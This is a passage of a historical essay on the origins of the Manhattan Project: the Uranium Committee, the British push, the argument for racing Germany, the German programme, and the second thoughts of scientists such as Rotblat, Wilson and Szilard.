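The Uranium Committee's three members were Briggs, who ran the National Bureau of Standards; Colonel Adamson of the Army; and Commander Hoover of the Navy. It first met on 21 October, with Szilard, Wigner and Teller among the guests. Reed lists Fermi as present, but *The Smyth Report* does not, and the Nuclear Museum says he refused to come because of a dispute with the Navy.

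Szilard had not planned to ask for money, but Teller passed on another physicist's opinion about how much the research could use, and Adamson asked what they needed. Szilard said about $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 with the experiments that would follow. Adamson then argued at length that a new weapon usually takes two wars to prove itself, and that morale wins wars anyway. Wigner replied that if this was true, perhaps somebody should review the Army's budget, and Adamson told him he could have the $2,000.

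Histories correctly give the figure as $6,000 but often date the money too early. *The atomic bomb* (2026), for example, says the committee allocated it in October 1939. The committee promised the money then, but Briggs did not report the first transfer until 20 February 1940. Columbia had spent only about $3,200 of it, on graphite and cadmium, when its next contract began in November 1940.

The committee reported to Roosevelt on 1 November 1939. It mentioned both power and bombs, and recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. Szilard then heard nothing for months. Fermi saw no reason to do anything until the money for graphite came, and turned to cosmic rays. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States did any experiments aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. So the letter had little visible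 effect on research in its first six months.

In March 1940 Einstein wrote again, this time to Sachs. In the letter, which *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997) reprints, he reported that the German government had taken over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute of Physics for secret work on uranium. Sachs passed the warning to Roosevelt, who suggested another meeting. The committee met in late April but made no definite recommendations, because researchers at Columbia would soon know how many neutrons graphite absorbed.

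The graphite result was good, and on 15 June a group of physicists recommended further work, with about $40,000 for measurements and $100,000 for an experiment using a fifth to a quarter of the material a reactor would need. Szilard recalled that Briggs appointed him, Fermi, Wigner and others to a technical subcommittee, then opened its meeting by telling them that the subcommittee would dissolve at the end of the day. Briggs worried that if the government spent half a million dollars and the chain reaction failed, Congress might investigate, and it would be awkward if the advisers had not been Americans of long standing. Szilard and Fermi were not citizens, and Wigner had only recently become one. Szilard blamed the decision to dissolve the subcommittee for a six-month standstill.

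Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) that June to organise civilian research for the military, and put Bush in charge. He also placed the Uranium Committee under it, with Briggs still as chairman. Columbia received a contract for $40,000 in November 1940, and other universities and companies followed. By November 1941 the NDRC had approved about $300,000 for sixteen uranium projects, compared with several million dollars for a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

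### The push from Britain

By early 1941, Wellerstein writes, the Uranium Committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely any time soon. Bush was hearing complaints that the committee was slow, and in April he asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent review. *The Smyth Report* says that Briggs suggested the review. Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, led it.

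Their report of 17 May listed three military uses of fission: radioactive material to spread over an enemy, power for ships, and bombs. They thought none was likely to matter within two years. They recommended a much stronger effort over the next six months, costing about $350,000, mostly for reactors. In June the NDRC voted $241,000 and asked for a second report, which arrived in July and drew attention to the new Berkeley results on plutonium.

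Meanwhile, the MAUD Committee in Britain was reaching its much more confident verdict. According to Ord, Briggs filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. The British heard nothing, so Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in their programme, flew to the United States to find out why. He told Lawrence about the British results, and both men began lobbying for a bigger effort. In September, Lawrence and Compton met in Chicago with James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's close colleague, and they agreed that the American programme needed a greater effort.

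It is easy to give Oliphant's visit too much credit, because Bush and Conant had already seen a draft of the British report informally that summer. Reed writes that a copy reached Bush through the NDRC's London office. Briggs had therefore not kept the news from the two men best placed to use it. Oliphant probably mattered because he gave eminent American physicists a reason to press Bush to act on the report.

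On 9 October 1941 Bush briefed Roosevelt and Vice-President Wallace. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb could be made and what it would cost, agreed to provide money from a special source, and restricted discussion of policy to six people. He had not yet ordered a bomb. Bush asked Compton for a third report. In November Compton's group estimated that, with every possible effort, the United States could have a significant number of bombs in three or four years, at a cost of roughly $80 million to $130 million.

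The British and American reports were not very independent, although *The Smyth Report* treats them as independent evaluations because Compton's group never received the British report. Lawrence, a member of the group, had talked to Oliphant, and Bush had told Compton about a British communication on the technical side of bombs.

Roosevelt approved the group's recommendations at the end of November. Bush took control of the work from the original committee, in what Wellerstein described to Grace as "something of a coup". He announced the new organisation on 6 December, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The attack made the work more urgent, but the decision to expand it came first. In March 1942 Roosevelt agreed with Bush that the Army should take over. The Army appointed its first commander, Colonel James Marshall, that summer and replaced him with Groves in September because the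 work was moving too slowly.

The spending figures in *The Smyth Report* and in Ord's history show how much changed.

| Date or period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 | First transfer from the Army and Navy |
| November 1940 | $40,000 | First NDRC contract, for Columbia |
| By November 1941 | About $300,000 | All sixteen NDRC uranium projects |
| October 1939 to September 1942 | About $15 million | The whole American programme |
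| September 1942 to August 1945 | About $1.8 billion | The whole American programme |

Ord compares the last two rows, and the last is about 120 times the one before it. But the third row suggests that the turning point came earlier. If the NDRC had approved only $300,000 by November 1941, almost all of the $15 million must have come in the ten months after that. Two years after Roosevelt received the letter, his government was still spending very little on uranium.

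### The dispute over the letter

The Nuclear Museum says there is no doubt that the letter was "vital", and the Library of Congress says it led to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy more cautiously calls Roosevelt's October 1939 approval the first of many decisions that led to the bomb. These accounts rely mostly on the order of events. The letter led to the Uranium Committee, which the Manhattan Project eventually replaced.

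Wellerstein replies that the committee did not lead to the project in any stronger sense, because the push to build a bomb came from Britain. He suspects that a similar committee would have appeared anyway, perhaps at the Naval Research Laboratory, and certainly by the time the NDRC existed. MIRI reports that Grace's own study reached much the same conclusion, that the Uranium Committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. Wellerstein says the letter became famous because the government slipped it into many early copies of the Smyth Report, and it was hard to object to the bomb if even a famous pacifist had thought it necessary.

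The Navy is not a very convincing substitute, at least for 1939, since it had just turned Szilard down. The NDRC is much more convincing. Bush proposed it to organise military research in general, and he also headed the Carnegie Institution, which employed physicists who had worked on fission since January 1939, so he is unlikely to have overlooked uranium. On this view, the letter gave the United States a head start of about eight months, from October 1939 to June 1940, during which the Uranium Committee's only grant was the $6,000.

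Defenders of the letter can answer that the $6,000 was important because it paid for graphite, which Fermi's measurement that spring showed would probably work as a moderator. *The Smyth Report* says that this result strengthened the case for more support, which led to the contract for $40,000. The Nuclear Museum's biography of Szilard also connects the letter with the materials for the first reactor. Since Union Carbide and the Navy had both declined to help, it's not obvious who else would have paid. Without the letter, Fermi might have had to wait until the NDRC was funding research in the second half of 1940.

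Such a delay would have affected plutonium much more than uranium-235. The reactor work led to the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235 from separation plants, and the best argument for building those came from Britain. Compton's November report did not cover making plutonium in reactors. He argued for that at Bush's meeting on 6 December, and within weeks Fermi's group was preparing to move to Chicago. If the group had been half a year behind, Compton would have had a weaker case and plutonium might have come later, but the Hiroshima bomb could still have been ready in August 1945.

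Wellerstein also concedes to the letter's defenders that the committee involved several scientists in uranium research who might otherwise have done other war work. Ord considers good scientists one of the scarcest resources in the effort, so their involvement could have mattered more than the money. But the committee did little to keep scientists on uranium research in its first year, when Fermi was studying cosmic rays and Szilard had no job. The contracts that kept them working on uranium came from the NDRC.

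The letter also opened a channel to Roosevelt. Sachs used it in the spring of 1940, but got only another meeting of a committee that then decided to wait. By October 1941 Bush reported directly to the President and did not need Sachs. Roosevelt may have listened to Bush more readily because the President had read about uranium two years before, though Wellerstein points out that Roosevelt had already heard of fission before the letter.

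The letter may even have delayed the bomb. It put Briggs in charge of uranium research, and he dismissed his most committed advisers and filed away the MAUD report. Without his committee, Fermi would not have spent the winter waiting for the government's graphite, and the British would have sent their report to somebody else. But Szilard had little luck with private donors, so he might have spent the same winter looking for money.

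### What evidence would settle it

Part of the disagreement comes from vagueness about dates. Wellerstein says it isn't clear that without Einstein the bomb "wouldn't have been built around the time it actually was built". "Around the time" could include a delay of several months, which could have decided whether the United States used the bomb on Japan. Showing that the letter mattered for Hiroshima would require evidence that it saved time on the uranium-235 bomb in particular.

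A good history of the schedule would help with this. If the separation plants determined when the first uranium bomb was ready, then graphite measurements in 1940 can't have brought it forward much. Ord found that about two-thirds of the programme's money went on construction, and most construction began after the Army took over. This supports Wellerstein's view, although the most expensive step may not have been the slowest.

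Bush's papers from the spring of 1940 could show whether he meant to include uranium in the NDRC before Roosevelt told him to absorb the committee. If he had no such plan, the letter gave the project a head start of more than eight months. Other records could show whether the Columbia results, as well as the British ones, persuaded Bush and Conant in the autumn of 1941. If they did, the early grants contributed to the decision. The Academy's reports suggest otherwise. The first, in May, concentrated on reactors and did not predict a weapon soon, while the third, in November, was about the uranium bomb and estimated how long it would take to build.

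In Britain, the Frisch–Peierls memorandum had no famous signatory and no friend of the prime minister to carry it, yet within a year and a half it led to a firm recommendation to build a bomb. It succeeded because it explained how the weapon would work and roughly how much uranium was needed. Einstein's letter explained neither, since nobody knew these things in August 1939. The letter probably brought the reactor work forward by some months, but there is little sign that it hastened the decision to build a bomb.

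## The argument for racing Germany

In a few lines of their March 1940 memorandum, Frisch and Peierls argued for building an atomic bomb before Germany did. If Germany had the bomb, or was going to have it, shelters could not protect large numbers of people, so the "most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Separating the uranium-235 would take at least several months, so Britain would be too late if it started only after learning that Germany had a bomb. Ord quotes Frisch's later, shorter version: "We were at war, and the idea was reasonably obvious."

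The argument has five premises:

- Germany could build a bomb during the war.
- It was probably trying to.
- A German monopoly would be catastrophic.
- An Allied bomb would deter Germany from using its own, or would end the war before Germany had one.
- No safer means would do.

The easiest premise to accept is that a German monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been dangerous. By Ord's figures, nine months of German bombing killed about 40,000 people in London, while the Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 at once. But preventing a monopoly did not justify every risk. In the summer of 1942, Teller noticed that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to ignite the air or the oceans. Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending the human race. The physicists went on only after calculations convinced them that a bomb could not start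 such a fire.

### What Germany had and what it lacked

Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, and Ord concludes that Germany had enough industry to build a bomb. The comparison shows that German leaders would pay for an expensive, untried weapon if somebody persuaded them. But Germany might not have been able to afford both the rocket and a bomb, and more money might not have supplied what its uranium project lacked.

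Ord thinks Germany's most serious shortage was of exceptional scientists. Ten physicists and four chemists who had won or would later win Nobel Prizes left Germany soon after Hitler took power. So did half of the German nuclear physicists whose work was cited at the time. Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory, personally warned Hitler about such losses in 1933.

The German project was also short of materials. *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (Walker 2005) quotes a November 1941 report in which Heisenberg estimated that a reactor would need five to ten tons each of heavy water and uranium metal. The Norwegian plant could not supply a large project, and Heisenberg did not expect large-scale production in Germany in 1942 without many more workers.

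If Popp and colleagues are right about how poor Germany's chances were, even in 1940, the premise that Germany could build a bomb in time was false or very nearly false. Nobody in London or Washington could have known this in 1940 or 1941.

### The German decision of 1942

During the first two years of the war, German leaders saw little need for a new weapon because they seemed to be winning, but some physicists were still thinking about one. Sometime between summer 1940 and summer 1941, von Weizsäcker applied for a patent that described using element 94 in a bomb.

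Then the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled. On 5 December 1941 the German Army called together the heads of the institutes working on uranium and asked them, for the first time, when the new weapons would be ready. It also asked whether the weapons could decide the war. Bush announced his expanded American organisation the next day.

Early in 1942 the German Army concluded that neither side could win the war with nuclear weapons, and it handed the project to the Reich Research Council, a civilian body. The Army had not ruled out a bomb. Its February report listed a uranium explosive among the tasks that would follow a working reactor, but the project did not yet have the materials to build the reactor.

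Belfield dates the decision to June 1942 and attributes it to Hitler, while Walker dates it some months earlier and attributes it to the Army. In June, Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and other leading officials that Germany might one day obtain explosives a million times more powerful than existing ones, but he didn't promise any. Speer went on to support the research. Belfield says that Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, and that arms production needed the labour and materials. He adds that Heisenberg could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere, which Walker doesn't mention in his account of the decision.

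Historians also disagree about whether the German physicists wanted to succeed. Walker (1990) argues in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* that the project was a nuclear weapons programme and that the scientists knew what they were doing. Popp and de Klerk think that the scientists, and even the Army, held back to avoid interesting politicians in a bomb.

Heisenberg's talks give some support to both views. In February 1942 he told officials that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive of unimaginable power, a strange thing to say if he wanted to discourage their interest. But he said much less about explosives in June, and nothing about them in a 1943 talk. Walker concludes that Heisenberg never delayed the work but did not push for weapons as hard as he could have. The Allies could not safely have relied on any reluctance on his part, since another physicist or a determined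 minister might have taken over.

### How far the reactors got

Reactor research continued almost to the end of the war. In Leipzig, Robert Döpel built a sphere with alternating layers of uranium metal (about 600 kilograms) and heavy water (about 150 litres). By April 1942 it was producing more neutrons than he put in. Ord says the Americans reached this point three months later. Heisenberg told Speer that a sphere three to six times as wide should sustain a chain reaction, but the physicists did not ask for a far larger project, and an accident in the prototype then set them back. After the war, Heisenberg realised that the Leipzig result could have justified such a project.

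Two groups later competed for the uranium and heavy water. Diebner's group arranged cubes of uranium in a lattice and got better results than Heisenberg's, which kept using plates even after a colleague's analysis favoured the lattice. For its last experiment, in 1945 at Haigerloch in south-west Germany, Heisenberg's group copied Diebner's cubes. The experiment had almost enough uranium and heavy water for a chain reaction. A chain reaction might have endangered the experimenters, because they had taken few precautions and Heisenberg wrongly believed that a reactor would always regulate itself.

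A working reactor would still have left Germany far from a bomb. The Americans took 31 months to get from Fermi's first reactor to the test in New Mexico, and they had far more money and people than the Germans.

One possible complication is the historian Rainer Karlsch's claim, which Walker accepts, that Diebner's group built and tested a small nuclear device in the last months of the war. It was designed to start reactions in small samples of enriched uranium and fusion fuel using shaped explosives. It isn't clear that any reactions took place, and not all historians are convinced by Karlsch's case. Walker says the device was nothing like the bombs dropped on Japan.

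### What an Allied bomb could deter

A threat works only if the other side hears it and believes it, and the Allies were keeping their bomb secret. *What Did the Nazis Know About the Manhattan Project* (2013) reproduces a story that Heisenberg told in 1945 at Farm Hall, the English country house where the British held ten German scientists and secretly recorded them. He said he had heard from the German Foreign Office about a year earlier that the Americans were threatening to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden unless Germany surrendered soon. When asked whether this was possible, he had said no with complete conviction.

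In a later version, a senior SS official asked him, and he answered that it was "absolutely possible". Nobody knows where the rumour came from. But if the first version is accurate, the leading expert on the German project would have advised his government to ignore such a threat even if it had been real. To deter Germany, the Allies would probably have had to show they had a bomb, for example by testing one in front of witnesses.

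It is also unclear how much an atomic threat would have added to conventional bombing, which by Ord's estimate killed about 400,000 German civilians without making Hitler surrender. He might have feared atomic retaliation in 1941, when he still expected to win and most German cities were intact. By 1945 he had much less to lose. The threat would therefore have been most persuasive before the Allies had a bomb.

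The other hope was to end the war before Germany had a bomb. Conventional forces did this before the first American test.

### Sabotage and spying

Sabotage, like secrecy, could slow Germany down. The Allies repeatedly attacked the Norwegian heavy-water plant, interrupting production and destroying some of its stocks, though Walker points out that heavy water was never the plant's first priority, because it mainly made nitrogen compounds for fertiliser and explosives.

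Sabotaging heavy water obstructed only the plutonium route. The Allies could not attack a uranium-235 plant unless they knew where it was, and Frisch and Peierls had warned that such a plant might be too small to attract attention. To look for signs of one, they suggested that the government check how Germany was using the Czech uranium mines, whether it was buying uranium abroad, and what Clusius, the inventor of thermal diffusion, was doing.

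Information of this kind would have cost far less than a bomb, but it might not have been reassuring, because Germany was collecting uranium, which it needed for a reactor as well as for a bomb. Still, Ord finds it surprising that Britain and the United States apparently did so little spying on the German project when fear of it was a main reason for their own. The trouble they took over heavy water makes this even harder to explain.

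Some news did reach the Americans by chance. In April 1941 Rudolf Ladenburg, a German émigré physicist, wrote to Briggs about a message a colleague had just brought from Berlin. According to the message, many German physicists were working on a uranium bomb under Heisenberg, who was trying to delay the work because he feared what would happen if it succeeded. But the message warned that he had to follow orders and that the Germans would probably solve the problem soon if it could be solved, so it urged the Americans to hurry.

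Two weeks later Szilard wrote to Rabi that Ladenburg was fairly sure many German physicists were working on a uranium bomb under Heisenberg. The line Walker quotes from this letter leaves out the supposed delay. The message proved wrong about the delay and the likelihood of success, but it was right that Heisenberg was working on uranium, and that was enough to alarm people.

### What the Allies knew, and when

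American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, a few months after the German Army had given up on building one during the war. In June Compton wrote to Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping fission bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no access to intelligence on the German project and assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own and had started sooner.

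Others shared Compton's concern. According to the Nuclear Museum, many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead. The museum also quotes a passage saying it would have been "unsound and dangerous" not to assume that German scientists had the full capacity of German industry behind them. In 1942, some people even discussed kidnapping Heisenberg in Switzerland.

The British had better information. They had a source inside Germany, the chemist Paul Rosbaud, who worked for a scientific publisher. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no significant progress. Its officers could follow Heisenberg's movements far more easily than they would have expected if he were running a secret weapons programme, and they saw no sign of the factories that a wartime bomb would require.

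Groves was not ready to rely on this. In January 1944 he wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington, that he agreed a German atomic attack was unlikely. But he would not treat the question as settled without an explanation for the repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material and for German scientists' early interest. This standard was very hard to meet, because Germany did have the material and its scientists had been interested early on, though neither fact proved that Germany was building a bomb.

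The lack of visible factories was also better evidence against a German bomb project in 1944 than it would have been in 1940. Frisch and Peierls had imagined a plant that nobody would notice. By 1944 the Americans had learned how large such plants had to be, and the one they had in Tennessee employed tens of thousands of people. The Germans could have hidden a bomb project only if they had found a much easier method, which Oppenheimer never entirely ruled out.

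American officials gradually changed how they talked about Germany. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told several members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of the same people that it *had been* in a serious race. Bush said at the June meeting that the Americans were probably now well ahead.

The strongest evidence came from the Alsos mission, an intelligence unit that followed the Allied armies into Europe looking for German nuclear research. In November 1944 the unit reached Strasbourg, where the Germans had a nuclear laboratory at the university. The scientists there refused to talk. HistoryNet describes how Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, read their papers instead, including correspondence with Heisenberg. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable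 time. He still wanted confirmation, and Groves apparently wasn't fully convinced until the Allies had captured the remaining scientists and materials in the spring of 1945.

### Belfield and Ord on the race

In Belfield's view, the race rested on this mistake. There was never a German bomb for the Manhattan Project to deter, and he thinks the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade.

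Belfield thinks Americans repeated the mistake in the late 1950s, when they feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. American intelligence predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. A new estimate in 1961 put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. He also mentions underestimates, such as the American belief that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb. So experts can badly overestimate a rival, but the missile gap doesn't show that they usually do.

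Ord, writing in the same year, is more sympathetic to the scientists. He calls racing a reasonable way to make sure that Hitler did not have the only bomb. Belfield also thinks the scientists were arguably right to join the project given what they knew, and both say that Germany never got close to a bomb. They differ mainly in that Ord considers a German bomb a serious threat even with hindsight, because Germany started early and had the industrial means.

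That seems too strong for the years after 1941. Germany's chances were probably poor from the start, and they became much worse once the Army decided to stop. But Belfield's evidence doesn't show that the Army was bound to stop. A German counterpart to the Frisch–Peierls memorandum might have persuaded a government willing to pay for the V-2. On this evidence, the threat was small but real when the war began and had almost disappeared by mid-1942.

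Ord says that signs of American work encouraged the German project, and Walker's documents illustrate how. In September 1941 von Weizsäcker sent the German armed forces information from a Swedish newspaper about an Allied bomb project, and told the education ministry that the Americans were ahead in nuclear physics. In his talk to Speer the following June, Heisenberg argued that Germany could hardly abandon uranium research when so many of the best American laboratories were working on it. Walker says the argument succeeded.

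Physicists in both countries had a personal interest in making this argument, because they were using the other country's work to win support for their own. After the German Army lost interest in the project, Harteck and von Weizsäcker were ordered to report for military service, and Heisenberg and a colleague had to use their connections to get the orders cancelled. Compton's memorandum was also convenient for him, since he wanted a faster American project and fear of Germany was a good argument for one.

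Fear of the Americans helped keep German reactor research going but did not lead to a bomb factory. Much of that fear came from American papers and broadcasts of 1939, which Heisenberg reminded his audience about, so the American decision to expand in late 1941 probably added little to it.

### Starting and continuing

The United States' decisions to expand its atomic bomb project in late 1941 and to continue it in late 1944 need separate justifications.

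The racing argument works well for 1941. The MAUD report had just judged a bomb practicable, German physicists had begun early, and nobody in Washington knew how far they had got. If Germany was close, spending a year gathering intelligence first might have let it get the bomb before the United States. The Americans could also stop if they learned that Germany wasn't close, so a fairly small chance of a German monopoly was enough to justify starting.

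But the option of stopping mattered only if someone was prepared to use it. There was already a good case for reconsidering by the end of 1943, yet according to Ord's figures the project instead became much bigger. More than half of all the spending came in 1944, after British intelligence had discounted the threat. The workforce peaked at just over 125,000 in June of that year, the month Stimson began to speak of the race with Germany in the past tense.

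Groves could reply that even a tiny chance of a German bomb was intolerable. Suppose that in December 1944 there was still one chance in a thousand of a German monopoly, and that continuing would remove it. Suppose also that stopping would have delayed the first bomb by two years, with a 1% risk of nuclear war in each year that the bomb existed. If *G* is again the harm of a German monopoly and *W* the harm of a nuclear war, continuing was worthwhile only if

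0.001*G* > 0.02*W*,

so a German monopoly would have had to be more than twenty times as bad as a nuclear war. These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones. But as the German threat approached zero, continuing became harder and harder to defend as protection against Hitler, however terrible a German bomb would have been.

There may have been other good reasons to finish the bomb, such as ending the war with Japan sooner, but they had nothing to do with a race. Bush had told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would change if they were considering using the bomb against Japan rather than Germany. Frisch and Peierls had doubted that Britain could ever use the bomb they proposed, because it would kill so many civilians. Their argument could justify having a bomb while Germany might get one, but not a first strike on a country that had none. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist,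 left the Los Alamos weapons laboratory because he saw no reason to stay once the German threat had gone.

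## Second thoughts among the scientists

Rotblat did not explain in print why he had left until *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He had accepted the racing argument in its narrowest form. He wanted an Allied bomb only to deter Hitler from using a German one, and never meant the Allies to use theirs. With hindsight he thought this reasoning foolish, because the threat would not have deterred Hitler.

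He had also thought of a bomb independently, in Warsaw early in 1939, after detecting neutrons from fission. He agonised for months over whether to work on it. His biographer, Brown (2025), writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that by August he believed a bomb using fast neutrons was feasible, seven months before Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum. His professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, could find nothing wrong with the idea but said he would not do such work himself.

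The German conquest of Poland decided the matter for Rotblat, and he proposed a research project to James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, in whose Liverpool laboratory he was working. In 1989 he told the historian Martin Sherwin that he felt more responsible than colleagues whom others had recruited, because he had started this work (*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History).

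Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944. *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from his essay, describes a dinner at the Chadwicks' house that March, where Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. Bohr talked to Rotblat about a future arms race between East and West. Rotblat could also see how much work a bomb took even in America, which made a German one seem unlikely. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he asked to leave.

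Security officers had a thick file accusing Joseph Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He could disprove the accusation because the agents had included dates. They let him leave on condition that he not tell his colleagues why, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. His departure could hardly set an example for his colleagues, since they were not supposed to know the real reason for it.

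### How far to trust the story

Rotblat gave slightly different versions of what Groves said. In his 1985 essay, he wrote that Groves called subduing the Soviets the "real purpose" of the bomb, though he admitted that he might not have the exact words. He told Sherwin that Groves had described it as one purpose among others. OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, an official American history, has "whole purpose". Groves could have said that the bomb would also be useful against the Soviet Union without meaning that Germany had been a pretext.

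The dates are uncertain too. Rotblat insisted to Sherwin that Chadwick told him the news about Germany in October 1944, before the Alsos mission reached Strasbourg, while the official history puts it in November. October is possible, since British intelligence had discounted the German project long before. But Rotblat also told Sherwin that he had arrived at Los Alamos in January, and Groves's biographer, Stan Norris, found an entry in Groves's appointment book showing that Rotblat was in Washington on 25 February, still on his way there.

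Norris made this point in a comment on *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein 2012), and asked why Rotblat, if he was so shocked in March, had stayed until December. Another reader replied by citing a 1998 interview in which Rotblat said he had not been able to rule out a German shortcut. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who exchanged emails with Rotblat and wrote about him in The New York Review of Books, likewise reports that the remark shocked Rotblat but that he left because of the news about Germany.

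Brown's more serious objection, as Wellerstein reports it, is that Chadwick partly pushed Rotblat out. Some French scientists on the project wanted to go home and see Joliot-Curie, by then a known Communist, and this had caused a row between Washington and London. Chadwick could simplify things by removing everyone who wasn't British from his team, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Chadwick also wanted him back in Liverpool to rebuild the physics department. After the war Rotblat went on teaching nuclear physics for some years to people he knew would join the British bomb programme.

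Rotblat's *Leaving the bomb project* acknowledges that it omits personal matters of some importance. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) adds that some of his papers are inconsistent with his account. Even so, Brown calls the departure "no less noble" for being more complicated. Rotblat may well have wanted to leave at a time when his departure also suited Chadwick. If so, his case is weaker evidence that a scientist could simply leave once the original reason for the work had gone.

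### Wilson's meeting

At Los Alamos, Rotblat had worked in the cyclotron group led by Robert Wilson, a young American who had been a pacifist before the war. A few months after Rotblat left, Wilson put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. He meant the title to make fun of the solemn lectures he remembered from Princeton.

In 1982, Wilson described the meeting in *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. He remembered about twenty people in a very cold building, sometime between January and April 1945. Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, had warned him that the security officers would make trouble. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer, who came and dominated the discussion.

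The scientists discussed why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer pointed out that the United Nations would hold its founding conference in San Francisco that April. The group thought it would be bad for governments to organise the peace without knowing that such a weapon was possible. They also suspected that the military would keep the bomb secret after the war unless somebody demonstrated it dramatically. They agreed that they should finish the bomb and demonstrate it.

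This argument has some merit, because if the Americans could make a bomb, others could too, and stopping work at Los Alamos would not have removed the danger. But the schedule did not fit the argument, since the delegates in San Francisco signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, three weeks before the first test. The argument also supported a demonstration rather than an attack on a city, and the people in the room had no power to order a demonstration. Wilson himself called the group's conclusion a "rationalization".

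### Why most people stayed

Rotblat asked other scientists, both at the time and much later, why they kept working on the bomb. They most often cited curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some would have put off the debate longer, because they believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all these people a minority with a social conscience, and thought most of their colleagues were content to let others decide.

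Many of them had also stopped asking the question. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that Richard Feynman, a young theorist at Los Alamos, said ruefully near the end of his life that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined. Wilson recalls in *Day After Trinity*, a documentary about Oppenheimer, that a "patriotic fever" had carried him into the war effort. He says he would like to think he would have walked away when Germany was defeated, and cannot understand why he didn't.

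Groves did what he could to keep people from reconsidering. Norris writes that Groves tried to limit the spread of the news about Germany so that the scientists would go on working. In March 1945 Groves and the undersecretary of war discussed whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves said that flinching would make a complete mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. The two men agreed that they would still need to go ahead after Germany's defeat ended the race.

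As early as May 1943, the committee overseeing the project favoured dropping the first bomb on a concentration of Japanese ships. Its members thought the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn anything from the bomb if it failed to explode. Scientists who had joined the project to deter Hitler were therefore working for officials who were already considering using the bomb against Japan.

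### Szilard's attempts of 1945

In January 1944 Szilard still wanted the public to see the bomb used. By the spring of 1945 he was trying to get the government to consider the long-term consequences first. As in 1939, he turned to Einstein, who wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard and saying he had much confidence in Szilard's judgement. Secrecy rules prevented Szilard from telling Einstein what he wanted to discuss with Roosevelt.

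In his memorandum, he pointed out that an enemy could attack the United States with atomic bombs without aircraft. Agents could smuggle the bombs in along the coast, truck them into cities and set them off later. Roosevelt died on 12 April with Einstein's letter unopened on his desk.

Szilard then tried to reach President Truman through an acquaintance with connections in Kansas City. He got an appointment with James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make secretary of state. He brought the chemist Harold Urey and another colleague, Walter Bartky, and wanted to discuss an international agreement. Szilard recalled that Byrnes worried about Soviet control of Poland, Romania and Hungary and thought the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Byrnes refused to pass the memorandum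 on to Truman. As they left, Szilard told his companions that the world would be better off if Byrnes had been born in Hungary and become a physicist, and he had been born in America and become secretary of state.

Szilard was right about the physics, but Byrnes wanted to know what the bomb could do for American diplomacy that year. Szilard's forecast of an arms race did not address that question. If anything, it gave Byrnes a reason to use the American lead while it lasted.

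After the Franck Report in June, Szilard drafted a petition. In the first version he opposed any use of the bomb. He softened it over several drafts, and in the final one he argued that atomic attacks on Japan "could not be justified" until the Allies had published their terms and given Japan a chance to surrender. That version is dated 17 July, the day after the first test, and has 70 signatures. The museum gives a range of 65 to 150 signers for the various drafts.

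Wigner took the petition to Oak Ridge, where it quickly gained supporters before the military stopped it. The officers argued that the text was a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable bomb. Many workers did not know what they were making, so they could not have made an informed decision to sign anyway. Szilard had once wanted secrecy to keep the bomb from Hitler, but it now prevented most of the people building the bomb from joining the debate about its use.

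Teller was supposed to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him not to, telling him that scientists knew too little about politics to exert that kind of pressure. Yet Oppenheimer had just signed advice to the government that there was "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Teller later said he was ashamed of letting Oppenheimer talk him out of the right intention.

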